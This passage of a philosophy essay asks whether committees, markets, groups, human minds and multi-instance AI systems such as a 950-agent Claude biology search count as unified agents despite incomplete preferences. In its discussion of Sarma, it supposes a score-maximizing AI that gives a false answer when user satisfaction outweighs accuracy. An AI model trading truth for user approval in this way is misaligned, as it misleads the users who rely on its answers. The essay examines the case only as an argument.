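He begins with two capacities that followers of Hume already attribute to agents: the capacity to find out what the world is like and to satisfy one's desires in it. Anything with both is an agent. An *ideal* agent has both as fully as possible and uses them *robustly*, meaning it would still do well if things were slightly different. Ordinary agents have reason to do exactly what their ideal counterparts would want them to do in their circumstances.

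Humeans would say that an ideal agent can want anything at all for its own sake. Smith argues that this contradicts the requirement of robustness:

1. Agents exist over time, so an ideal agent has to have and use its capacities at every moment of its existence.
2. Its earlier self could deceive its later self, sabotage its plans or let its capacities decay. If it just happened not to want to do these things, its success would be fragile.
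3. So an ideal agent must want, simply because it is ideal, to have these capacities and not to interfere with its own use of them. It also needs enough self-control to act on these desires when it feels apathetic or tempted.
4. Other agents could deceive, sabotage or neglect it too. So an ideal agent must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

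Smith concludes that everybody has a reason to help others have these capacities, a reason not to interfere with their use, and a reason to do whatever they themselves want. The first two are moral reasons because they apply whatever the agent wants. The reason not to interfere doesn't cover people who are themselves interfering. Only agents who can think of helping and interfering as options have these moral reasons, but the reasons apply to their treatment of every being with the two capacities, including infants and many animals.

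Bad action is no problem for Smith either, because ordinary agents have the two capacities without being ideal. His fourth step is the most open to objection. Smith calls the desires to help and not interfere the most straightforward explanation of an ideal agent's security, which allows for others. An agent might instead protect itself with strong defences, or by making sure nobody else is powerful enough to interfere. Smith could reply that defences can fail and rivals can appear, whereas ideal agents want to leave each other alone in all nearby circumstances.

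But that reply explains only why an agent needs goodwill from others, not why the agent must return it. Smith makes the goodwill mutual by requiring the others to be ideal too, so that they need the same protection. An agent surrounded by completely loyal servants, though, would seem just as secure even if it cared nothing about them. Smith also needs an answer to David Enoch, who asks why an ordinary being should care about the standards of agency at all.

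### Whether these accounts require complete preferences

None of the three philosophers lists completeness as a condition of agency. If their accounts require it, the requirement has to follow from something else they say.

One reason for caution is that completeness is a condition on preferences, and constitutivists are mainly interested in actions. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action II*, argues that decision theory has no satisfactory way of getting from rational choices to rational actions. In his example, Mary prefers a particular apple to a particular pear. If she climbs an electric fence to get the apple and predictably loses her sense of taste, she has acted irrationally, even though she got the fruit she preferred. A decision theorist could include the fence in the description of the outcome, but the example still shows that we can't derive a theory of action directly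 from her preference between the fruits.

Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing may seem to require complete preferences. In her example, a person has conflicting desires to do A and B, and a principle that favours A. Someone with a preferential gap between A and B has no ranking to appeal to, so whatever settles the choice might seem to be just another force inside them.

A principle of choice doesn't have to rank the options. "If neither is better, keep what you have" and "if neither is better, toss a coin" are both principles. Either can apply to every similar case, which is all the thin categorical imperative requires. *Self-Constitution* also contrasts testing with weighing. If reason tests maxims rather than weighing them on a common scale, two incompatible maxims can both pass, and passing doesn't make one better than the other.

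Korsgaard does say that a just person has principles she can follow whatever happens. Such principles must always permit at least one option, which is a much weaker requirement than ranking every pair. The pizza committee's veto rule fails this requirement when there is no pizza on the table yet. Maximality meets it because, with finitely many options and no cycles of strict preference, the chooser always has at least one option to which she prefers no other.

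Korsgaard's concern with unity over time also gives her good reason to want a policy for handling gaps. If the foundation makes both trades in the souring tree, it has undone its own work, much as Jeremy did. The Caprice Rule prevents this, so her concern doesn't commit her to closing the gaps.

Velleman's reply about the shrimp sounds more like a demand for a ranking, since he says the cook aims to do whichever thing makes more sense. An essay in his *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2014) defends the axioms of decision theory by arguing that preferences that satisfy them are easier to understand. If gaps in people's preferences made those people hard to understand, that would be a reason to close the gaps.

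Incomplete preferences often don't make an agent unintelligible. We can easily understand someone who can't decide between the army and the priesthood, since either career would make sense for them. Hazlett mentions that Velleman doesn't regard ambivalence as always a vice. Once the person has become a priest, that choice is part of who they are, and carrying on may make more sense than switching to a slightly worse military career than the one they turned down. Aiming to be intelligible can therefore discourage the same wasteful changes of course as the Caprice Rule, without requiring a complete ranking in advance.

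Smith comes closest to requiring completeness. He says we can understand the weights of his three reasons through a combined ranking of outcomes by the value they realize. When the reasons conflict, the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is most like the mix in a world where everybody is ideal. But he expects this similarity to be vague, so the weights will almost certainly be vague too.

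Smith thinks further reflection might make the weights precise, but allows that it might not. In that case, people could commit themselves to particular weights, or a society could adopt rules that fix them. Neither would be necessary if every agent already had a complete ranking. Smith also says that ideal agents have a plan for every contingency, but an agent can plan what to do in each situation without ranking all the alternatives.

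Joseph Raz's work on *incommensurable* options suggests that gaps in preferences are compatible with rational agency. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good, as may be true of a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. In a later essay, "Incommensurability and Agency", he contrasts two views of how reasons relate to action. On the rationalist view, reasons require us to take the option they support most strongly. On the classical view, which Raz defends, reasons make options *eligible*, and the will chooses among them. Someone who becomes a clarinettist out of a love of music acts for a good reason, even though it doesn't defeat the reasons for becoming a lawyer.

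Raz also argues that refusing to compare some things is part of what it takes to have them. People who think that enough money could make up for losing a friend don't have the attitude that friendship requires. If he is right, an agent that ranked all its options on a single scale could not take part in some of the relationships that people value most.

Ruth Chang disagrees with Raz about options that can't be compared, because she thinks a justified choice depends on how the options compare. But she believes most hard choices are between options on a par, which can still be compared. When options are on a par, she argues, people can *commit* themselves to one and so give themselves a new reason to choose it, or they can drift into one without committing to it. On her view, part of being an agent is being able to add reasons of one's own when the existing ones don't settle the choice.

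Both views allow rational agents to have preferential gaps, but they give an important role to the chooser's will. A person who can't rank law against music can still settle on music and make that choice their own. So if the foundation isn't a rational agent, its inability to rank children against forests isn't enough to explain why. The reason would have to be that its two trustees, with their vetoes, don't together form anything that could make a choice of its own.

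## Whether a committee has the unity that agency requires

People often talk about groups as agents, as when they say that a company entered a new market or a university changed its mind about a merger. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such talk can be literally true, because some organizations are unified rational agents in their own right. If so, a committee might be one too, even if its preferences are incomplete.

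### What List and Pettit require

Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, sets out their conditions before criticizing them. To be an agent, a system must have:

- representational states, such as beliefs
- motivational states, such as desires or preferences
- a capacity to process both and act on them

These conditions concern what a system's states do, not what the system is made of. Anything that meets them has *functional agency*. List and Pettit think that even a robot can meet them, with its program turning its "beliefs" and "desires" into movements, and that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can too.

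List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes *supervene* on its members' contributions, meaning that the group's attitudes can't change unless those contributions do. They therefore reject the idea that a group exists independently of its members. But they also deny that a group's view is simply the majority's view, because majority views can be inconsistent with one another.

### The three judges

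Their example is a breach-of-contract case of a kind that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first discussed. Three judges must decide whether the defendant had a contractual obligation not to do something, and whether the defendant did it. The defendant is liable if and only if the answer to both questions is yes.

| | Obligation not to do it? | Did it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
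| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the defendant had an obligation, broke it and isn't liable. This contradicts a legal rule that all three judges accept.

The problem also arises outside courts. Suppose three climate experts consider whether emissions are above some threshold, whether emissions above that threshold would cause a certain rise in temperature, and whether that rise will happen. One expert says yes to all three, another says yes only to the first, and the third says yes only to the second. Majorities then accept both premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them.

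List and Pettit have a general theorem about linked questions like these. No method of combining individual judgments can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of consistent individual views (*universal domain*)
- give the group a consistent and complete set of views (*collective rationality*)
- give every member equal weight (*anonymity*)
- settle each question using only the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question (*systematicity*)

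They recommend giving up systematicity. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the court votes only on the first two questions and derives the verdict from the results. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree with that verdict. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, the court votes only on liability, takes no view on the premises, and finds the defendant not liable. A group can also assign different premises to different members, but then it gives up anonymity as well.

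The court can also avoid contradicting itself by using a veto rule, under which it accepts a claim only if every judge does. This works because each judge's views are consistent and include everything the court accepts. But in this case the judges disagree on all three questions, so the court has no view on any of them. Collective rationality requires both consistency and completeness, and the veto rule gives up completeness. The pizza committee's preferences likewise have gaps but no cycles. So the theorem doesn't show that a veto committee is incoherent, although a court that so often had no opinion would be of little use.

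### Why a procedure is not yet an agent

Pauer-Studer agrees that a group needs some way to avoid contradictions, but denies that having one makes it an agent. A voting procedure is a means to an agent's ends, she argues, so there must already be an agent who can judge whether the procedure suits those ends. A robot can't question the program that defines what it is, but a court can ask whether it should vote on the premises or on the verdict, and it needs a reason for its answer.

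List and Pettit accept some of this. They write that a group that gives some questions priority over others must be capable of critical reflection, and they later describe group agents as persons who can recognize obligations and answer to others. Pauer-Studer objects that they add these capacities to the functional model without explaining how the two fit together. When a hungry person walks to a café, the functional model covers the desire for food, the belief that the café sells it, and the walking. It leaves out the person's judgment that hunger is a good reason to go, and the role of that judgment in producing the intention they act on.

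This is a good objection to the view that a voting rule is enough for agency, but a functional description might still cover what is missing. Pauer-Studer says that deliberation and responsiveness to reasons have no purely functional description, but she gives little argument for this. A group might regularly compare its procedures with its stated aims and replace the procedures that fit badly, and we could describe that process in functional terms too.

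Her claim that the agent comes before the procedure also raises a puzzle about how groups begin. A new charity can't choose its own first procedure, so its founders have to choose it, and they are not yet the charity. Perhaps a group becomes an agent when it can assess and change the procedures its founders gave it, in which case its agency would depend more on its power to revise the rules than on where they came from.

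### Where a group's norms come from

Pauer-Studer's own account starts from Velleman's idea that an action should make sense to whoever performs it. She argues that it must make sense in light of the agent's *normative identity*, meaning the values, norms and projects that the agent endorses. A group gets this identity from its constitution, which settles its legal form, structure and aims. These supply standards for judging the group's actions and decision procedures. A university department, for instance, needs decisions it can justify, so simply counting its members' preferences may not be a suitable procedure.

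A company that claims to protect its workers but moves production to countries with poor labour protections is acting incoherently by this standard. The move would make sense only for a company committed to ruthless profit-seeking. Pauer-Studer also discusses the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which split into an accounting branch and a consulting branch in 1989. The branches competed harshly and separated in 2000, and the accounting branch then set up its own consulting business. The internal rivalry had already weakened the firm before its part in the Enron scandal finally ruined its reputation. The rivalry made little sense for a firm trying to succeed as a whole, even though each branch may have had sensible reasons for competing.

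This account explains how a group can have norms of its own without a mysterious group mind, but those norms needn't be moral. Pauer-Studer's examples of group agents include cartels as well as charities and universities. A cartel's rules might cap each member's output and penalize anyone who exceeds the cap. By those rules, a member who secretly sells more at a lower price acts badly, even though customers benefit.

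Pauer-Studer expects public scrutiny to push groups towards ethical conduct. Companies have to justify themselves to other people, and many adopt ethical codes, which become part of the identity we can judge them by. But this gives little protection against groups that operate in secret, as cartels usually do, or that don't depend on anyone's goodwill. A company could also restore its coherence by repealing an inconvenient code. So the specific norms in a group's constitution don't bind it in the sense of applying regardless of what it wants. At most, every group agent is bound to act in ways that make sense given what it is.

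### Four cases and three tests

We can now compare four systems:

- a market, like the one in which Ann and Ben trade apples and bread
- a *bare veto committee*, such as two trustees who each have a veto but share no statement of purpose
- a *chartered committee*, with a statement of purpose and an agreed procedure for revising its aims
- a team of about 950 AI agents that the company Anthropic set to work on a biology problem in 2026

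The functional test is List and Pettit's. A system passes a Velleman-style test if the whole system guides its behaviour by what makes sense for it to do, which requires some conception of itself. It passes a Korsgaard-style test if it has a constitution that makes some decisions its own, so that its behaviour is not only the outcome of a struggle between its parts. Neither Velleman nor Korsgaard designed a test for these four cases, so the verdicts below are interpretations.

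| System | Functional | Velleman-style | Korsgaard-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Partly | No | No |
| Bare veto committee | Mostly | No | Depends on why the members obey the rule |
| Chartered committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team of AI agents | Yes | Partly | Perhaps only as part of a larger agent |

The functional test is easier to apply to a market if agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They allow that an organized group of agents can itself be an agent. A market does well on some of the seven capacities. If frost destroys an apple crop, the price of apples may rise before most shoppers hear about the frost, so prices carry information and respond to news. But the market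 makes no plans, and its only preferences are for changes that leave no trader worse off.

The market clearly fails the other two tests. Ann can explain why she bought apples and Ben can explain why he bought bread, but there is no further explanation of what the market was trying to do. Nobody has the authority to decide for it either. The company that runs a stock exchange can suspend trading after a crash, but then the company is the agent.

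The bare veto committee has clearer preferences and can act on them when its members agree. It may lack shared beliefs, since the trustees might disagree about the chance of an epidemic. It fails the Velleman-style test because each trustee guides only their own vote by what makes sense. If the foundation misses a chance to save ten more children without losing any forest, each trustee can explain their own votes, but the outcome serves no purpose they share, a problem much like Arthur Andersen's.

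Korsgaard's test is harder to apply. A veto gets its authority from the rule rather than from being stronger than other votes, which is how decisions are supposed to work in her Constitutional Model. If both trustees accept the rule as the right way to settle their common affairs, a trade they approve looks like an act of the foundation. But they may obey it only because each holds one of two keys to the safe, in which case the foundation is the site of a conflict that neither can win. Its choices could be identical in both cases, so we couldn't tell from a complete record of its preferences whether it passes.

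A charter removes most of these doubts. The foundation's charter might commit it to saving children and preserving forest, and require both trustees' consent before it sacrifices either for the other. The trustees can then ask whether a plan makes sense for a foundation with those purposes, and the charter specifies who may decide and how the aims can change. The charter doesn't have to set an exchange rate between children and hectares, whereas a completion contract makes the committee behave as if it had set one. A group can therefore have all the unity these tests require and still have incomplete preferences.

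### The 950 Claude agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Agents running Anthropic's Claude model searched DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and found a family whose genes sit beside long rows of repeated DNA. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

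*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how researchers gave a team of agents a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

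An agent made the discovery during a detour. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing a report. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues contrast this with ordinary search software, which sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and misses anomalies outside them. People did all the laboratory experiments (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026).

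This team is not a veto committee, since its members were instances of one model working from one brief, and none of these accounts describes them as having competing goals. They resemble List and Pettit's division of labour, in which different members work on different questions. Being copies doesn't make them a single agent, just as identical training doesn't make a thousand accountants a single agent. If the team was unified, that was due more to the shared brief and the way it organized its tasks than to its members being copies.

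The team easily passes the functional test because it kept records of what it had found, pursued a goal, and changed its plans in response to evidence. As Chai and Railton point out, people still set most AI agents' goals and the agents are free to choose only sub-goals and plans, but the detour shows that this freedom can include a great deal.

The Velleman-style test gives a less definite answer. An agent could explain a detour as a way of carrying out the brief, and the reviewing agent could check whether the explanation made sense. On Pauer-Studer's version of the test, the brief might count as a very thin constitution. But the accounts of the search mention no procedure the team could use to question whether the brief was worth pursuing, or to replace it.

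On a Korsgaard-style test, the team got its authority from the people who wrote the brief, and it may have acted only as a research department does, as part of a company. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. The more closely people guided the search, the stronger the case for attributing the discovery to a larger group that includes them.

### Where the tests disagree

The functional test and the constitutivist tests give different results most clearly for the bare veto committee. It can hold preferences and act on them, but it has no conception of itself and may have no constitution that its members recognize. The third premise of the argument about committees is plausible for such a committee, and more so for a market, but it is false of a chartered committee. The premise therefore needs to specify how a committee is organized, not just that it has several subagents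 or incomplete preferences.

This makes it harder to combine the third premise with the second. A bare veto committee can avoid exploitation, but in the sweetening tree it misses a sure gain because nothing commits both trustees to completing the two trades. A charter could commit them. Greater effectiveness is therefore some reason for a committee to adopt the kind of structure that would also make it an agent.

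However, it might become more effective without doing so. A designer could build software whose parts have different goals but can't back out of a package of trades. The system would get the gain without any conception of itself or any way to revise its aims. It would probably fail the Velleman-style test, and Korsgaard might say that the designer's rule acts on the parts instead of enabling them to act as a whole.

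### Sarma's case against the pure maximizer

So far, the worry has been that a system with divided values may not be unified enough to be an agent. Sarma has the opposite worry, that norms can't really govern a system that puts all its values on one scale, because it will give up any of them for enough of the others. In Sarma's example, factual accuracy contributes 100 points to a system's score and user satisfaction contributes 10. If a false answer would bring 101 points of satisfaction, the system would give that answer.

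Sarma therefore requires an agent to treat some violations as forbidden, not just undesirable. Sarma calls this *incommensurability*, in a different sense from Raz's. Sarma also requires *apophatic responsiveness*, the capacity to stop when a boundary is threatened, even if continuing has the highest expected value.

Sarma's argument for this capacity starts from the limits of physical systems, which can't attend to everything, have limited energy, and have to use shortcuts. These mechanisms will sometimes fail, so a system that follows norms needs some way to detect failures. If the detector works by reasoning, it depends on an ability that may itself have failed, so it needs another detector to check it, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that the detector must interrupt the system directly, as pain makes someone pull their hand off a hot stove. A pure maximizer can't have such a detector,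 because maximizing its objective determines everything it does.

The example about accuracy works for weighted sums, but not for a *lexicographic* chooser, which compares options by accuracy first and considers satisfaction only when two options are exactly equal in accuracy. No amount of satisfaction can make up for any loss of accuracy. Sarma replies that such a system must stop improving accuracy at some point in order to work on satisfaction, and that this reveals the point at which accuracy becomes tradeable. This is true of a system that settles for "accurate enough", but not of a strictly lexicographic one. A strictly lexicographic chooser has complete preferences, yet if both values vary continuously, no utility function can represent them, so a chooser can rank every option without putting every value on one scale.

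Even an ordinary utility maximizer can respect an absolute boundary if it has finitely many options and knows their outcomes. We can give every option that crosses the boundary a lower utility than every option that doesn't, and include stopping among the permitted options. Sarma would say the system still stops only because stopping scores higher. But that disagreement is about the mechanism behind the behaviour, which we couldn't identify from the system's choices alone.

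Sarma has a stronger case when outcomes are uncertain. If the penalty for crossing a boundary is a million points, a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it lowers the expected score by only one point, and a maximizer will take that chance for a gain of two. Making the penalty infinite doesn't help, because every option with any chance of crossing the boundary would then be infinitely bad, and the system couldn't distinguish a tiny risk from a certainty. Similarly, a doctor who refused to give any treatment that might conceivably kill the patient could hardly treat anyone, so a usable boundary has to permit some risks.

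It's also doubtful that language models are pure maximizers. Training adjusts a model to raise a score, but the trained model doesn't calculate that score each time it produces a word. Sarma draws a similar distinction when defending human agency, arguing that natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced people with mechanisms that follow their own logic and can override their impulses. Sarma thinks training is different because any disposition it produces is a weighted part of the reward function. But how a disposition arose doesn't settle how it works afterwards. If selection could produce a mechanism that stops people from maximizing, we need a further argument that training can't do the same in a network.

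Finally, the regress argument shows at most that a *reliable* follower of norms needs an alarm that doesn't depend on reasoning. Sarma treats having such an alarm as the line between agents and mere instruments, with nothing in between. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a smart robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent to some small degree, and they treat regulating oneself by norms as a further capacity of more sophisticated agents. For them, the ability to assign expected values to possible behaviours also counts towards agency, whereas for Sarma a system that only maximized those values wouldn't be an agent at all.

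### Whether a veto is a categorical boundary

A veto looks like the kind of boundary Sarma wants. The trustee who cares about children will not accept one fewer survivor for any amount of forest. Her objection also stops a trade, whereas a single maximizer would only count the loss against it. Sarma dismisses AI safety filters, which block certain outputs, as external management, but the trustee's veto is part of how the foundation makes its decisions.

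Her veto still protects the number of children saved, not a norm. She is a maximizer and would let one child die to save two others. She objects only when the total falls, so what she blocks depends on the foundation's current plan. If that plan saves 1,000 children, she will block one that saves 999, but if it saves 990, she will welcome the same alternative. What a norm against making claims without evidence forbids doesn't depend on the current plan in this way.

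A veto also protects only what the members care about. If one trustee cared only about paperclips and the other only about postage stamps, neither would block a plan that made more of both by killing people. Members can give up their vetoes too, as John and David do when they sign a contract about pizza. A committee has a categorical boundary only if it would refuse some things even when all its members want them.

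A charter could provide this. Suppose the foundation's charter forbids bribery and lets an auditor freeze suspicious payments, even when both trustees approved them. If the auditor is an officer of the foundation, the freeze is the foundation's own act, much as a demand by Canada's foreign minister is Canada's. An auditor usually has to think before freezing a payment, so this may not be the direct alarm Sarma has in mind. The paper leaves open how to design an institution that meets its criteria.

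The auditor's power doesn't depend on whether the foundation can rank children against forests. The trustees could agree on an exchange rate between the two and keep the auditor, or leave them unranked and have no auditor. But if the trustees merged their goals into a single utility function and let it determine everything the foundation did, including whether to pay a bribe, the foundation would have settled its internal conflict and, by Sarma's standard, would no longer be an agent.

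## Human minds as committees and the argument from parity

If people turn out to be committees, it is awkward to deny that committees are agents. Most of us have wanted two incompatible things at once, such as to go home and to stay, and many would say that a different part of them wanted each. Several theories of mind take this way of talking fairly literally.

### What the parts of a mind are supposed to be

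The rationalists are a loose community of writers who discuss reasoning and AI, mostly on the forum LessWrong. Their most detailed theory of this kind is Kaj Sotala's *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of posts he started in 2019. It combines ideas from AI, neuroscience and psychotherapy, and a "part" means something different in each field.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) similarly attributes the brain's abilities to thousands of specialized subsystems. Minsky describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This made him angry enough to keep working, although Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. In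 Minsky's terms, Work had used Anger to stop Sleep. He reasoned that Work couldn't switch Sleep off directly because an animal that could do that would soon wear itself out. His evidence here is an anecdote and a guess about evolution, which would fit many other ways of dividing up a mind.

Global workspace theory, which comes from consciousness research, concerns how such subsystems share information. It describes consciousness as a workspace that many brain systems can use but that holds only one item at a time. When an item enters the workspace, many systems start working on it together. In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala calls the theory a component of a multiagent model. That seems right, because the theory alone doesn't imply that the subsystems have goals. A system that recognizes faces, for example, could contribute to the workspace without having any goals.

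Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz, has the parts that are most like people. *Exiles* hold memories of painful events, *managers* arrange a person's life so that those memories don't surface, and *firefighters* step in when they do. Someone with an exile from an old romantic rejection might have a manager that stops them from asking anyone out and a firefighter that makes them drink when a date turns them down. A calm and compassionate *Self* is supposed to lie behind the parts.

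In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala tries to show that ordinary machine learning could produce something similar. He imagines a robot that has to learn about the world without destroying itself. It stores memories of near-disasters, trains one subprogram to block actions that might lead to another, and trains a second to get the robot out of danger. The subprograms vote on what enters the robot's workspace, and at each step the robot picks one item at random, with probability proportional to its votes. The robot acts on any intention that stays in the workspace long enough. Another subprogram monitors the robot's behaviour and generates an account of it in terms of a single "I", although it has no access to which subprograms were responsible.

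Sotala can answer the objection that dividing a person into smaller people explains nothing, because these subprograms aren't little people. Elsewhere, Sotala allows that a part may be just a set of beliefs that a single system uses only some of the time.

The robot shows that such a design is possible, but it doesn't show that brains have it. Sotala admits there is conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence for Internal Family Systems. In *Internal Family Systems*, Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024) cite three studies with some support for the therapy, but worry that encouraging people with psychosis to split themselves into parts could harm them. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026) report on 30 patients enrolled in a 16-week group programme. Symptoms fell by about 0.6 of a standard deviation,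 but there was no control group, so something other than the therapy may have caused the improvement.

*A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) used a better design to test whether the programme works. But an effective treatment wouldn't prove that the parts exist. Picturing a fear as a separate character may help someone think about it calmly even if the fear has no goals of its own.

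Sotala has stronger support from research on how brains select movements. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a model in which brain systems send competing "bids" to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help choose actions. A strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action wins. If a velociraptor bursts into a restaurant, the diner's threat system outbids the hunger system and the diner runs.

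Sotala explains *akrasia*, acting against one's better judgment, in much the same way. Someone who thinks they should stop checking their phone may keep doing it because checking it has often been rewarding, and some of their brain systems still aren't convinced that stopping would be better.

### Ainslie's successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides people up by time. As *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) recounts, he observed that animals, like people, tend to prefer the larger of two rewards when both are far off, and the smaller one when it is close. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, attributes this to the way a reward loses its force in proportion to its delay. In a simple version of the formula, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

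A / (1 + D).

Suppose someone can have a reward worth 40 on a certain day or one worth 100 two days later. Ten days before the first reward, they value the two at 3.6 and 7.7, so they plan to wait for the larger one. On the day itself the values are 40 and 33, so they take the smaller one. If each day of delay instead reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, the ratio between the two values would stay constant, and the person would never change their mind.

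According to *Cognitive requirements of competing neuro-behavioral decision systems*, Ainslie treats the pulls of a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one as two interests within the person. The long-term interest can win by a kind of bargaining that depends on self-prediction. If giving in today makes the person likely to give in every time, more than today's reward is at stake. For example, if the same choice comes up every three days, the smaller rewards from three choices have a combined present value of 55.7 and the larger ones 61.1, so someone who decides on all three together will wait for the larger rewards.

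The behavioural evidence here that preferences reverse is better than any evidence behind Internal Family Systems. But it is not evidence that several selves exist, because a single chooser who used this formula would show the same reversals.

### Whether people behave like veto committees

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth conjectured that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers in most situations. He reasoned that evolution should remove preferences that let others exploit us, but that there is no particular reason for it to remove path dependence, and human behaviour looks highly path-dependent. He also proposed scanning all the connections in a human brain and calculating what it is optimizing, which nobody can do yet. He would bet on finding several optimizers that negotiate with each other, not just one.

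Ainslie's work counts against the part of the conjecture about exploitation. *Akrasia as a collective action problem* gives the example of Maud, who sets her alarm for six at bedtime and keeps hitting the snooze button in the morning. Suppose she would pay a dollar at night to have the alarm on and a dollar in the morning to have it off. Someone could then take two dollars a day from her without changing how she sleeps. If the two Mauds formed a committee in which each had a veto, the alarm would stay as it was and nobody could collect anything. But Maud's two selves take turns controlling her, so neither can veto the other's trade.

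A reader of Wentworth's essay raised another objection, that subagents in a global workspace would seem to win by majority or plurality, and that people who struggle with themselves look more like a tug-of-war than a committee that needs unanimous agreement. Sotala replied that we shouldn't take unanimity literally. Some subagents can block a particular decision, and if we ignore those that don't care about it or are too weak to affect it, the rest look like a committee whose members must all agree.

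His example of Eric shows what such a blocker might be like. Eric learned as a child that refusing people was unsafe, so as an adult he says yes to everything and has no time for himself. No other part of him can overrule the one that blocks "no". Instead, a second part keeps him away from people who might ask for something, and a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for letting them down.

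The loose reading is more realistic, but it loses the guarantee against cycles that made Wentworth's committee interesting. Unanimity rules out cycles only if the same members have a veto every time. If Eric's concern for his health can block a cigarette in the morning but not after a bad day at work, he may buy a packet, throw it away and buy another.

Sotala also says that the brain's weighted bids amount to an implicit expected-utility calculation. If the weights were fixed, a person would have one complete ranking with no preferential gaps. But the weights seem to change with stress and habit, so people may have neither a stable utility function nor the stable gaps of a veto committee.

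### The argument from parity

We don't need Wentworth's exact model to see why this matters for AI. A looser kind of committee is enough for the following argument:

1. Human minds consist of competing parts.
2. Humans are nevertheless agents, and rational norms bind them.
3. No relevant difference separates human minds from composite AI systems.
4. So being composite does not exempt an AI system from those norms.

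This is an inference from the works above, but Sotala and Wentworth don't draw it themselves. Its conclusion is modest, because an AI system might be exempt for some other reason, such as not understanding what it does.

The first premise is plausible if "parts" means specialized systems that push a person towards different actions. It is much more doubtful if each part must have its own goals, as the foundation's trustees do, because we can model a system as a committee even if it isn't one. The argument also requires humans and AI systems to be composite in the same sense. A single neural network with conflicting tendencies may be composite roughly as a person is, but a team of programs with separate goals, memories and bank accounts is composite in a much stronger sense, and we can learn little about it from evidence about human minds.

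### One body to act with

Korsgaard's defence of the second premise is compatible with people having parts. *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) is her reply to Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's identity over time involves nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected events. She grants this for the sake of argument but argues that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents.

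Korsgaard begins with people whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, each half seems unaware of what the other is doing, and one such man tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. If the halves disagree and each sends its own orders to the limbs, neither achieves anything. They have to reach a "unanimous decision somehow", she writes, because they have only one body to act with. Outside the laboratory they usually manage this, as when the left half turns the neck to look at something and the right half feels the tug and looks too.

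A body that lasts for decades could still belong to a succession of agents, so Korsgaard adds a second reason. Careers, friendships and families take years, and nobody can pursue them without counting on their own future cooperation. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that someone leads one life because they are one person.

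Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies to Parfit like Korsgaard's fail. One worry is that Korsgaard shows only that being a single agent is useful, which depends on what a person wants. A drifter with no long-term plans would have less reason to be one agent over time. But even the drifter has only one body to act with, so this worry has less force against the argument from the body.

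Korsgaard also thinks agents come in different sizes. A nation is a group of people with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state, and so an agent, by adopting a way to settle conflicts and make decisions. If parts can achieve unity in this way, the parts of an AI system might too.

### Whether AI instances face the same need

Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of one AI model, each with its own trading account. One copy buys a share while another sells the same share, and both orders go through. The company wastes money on fees, but neither copy stops the other from acting, whereas two halves of a brain that send contradictory orders to one body do stop each other. Copies that can act separately therefore don't face the first of Korsgaard's two needs.

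In a footnote to her article, Korsgaard considers a similar case, Bernard Williams's idea of a type of person with many copies alive at once. She says the type would not be a person, because the copies wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. But she accepts Thomas Nagel's *series-person*, who is replaced each year after the age of thirty by a new replica, because a series-person could carry out plans and keep up relationships. By this reasoning, an AI agent that works on one project for months, with each instance leaving notes for the next, is more like a person than a hundred copies working side by side.

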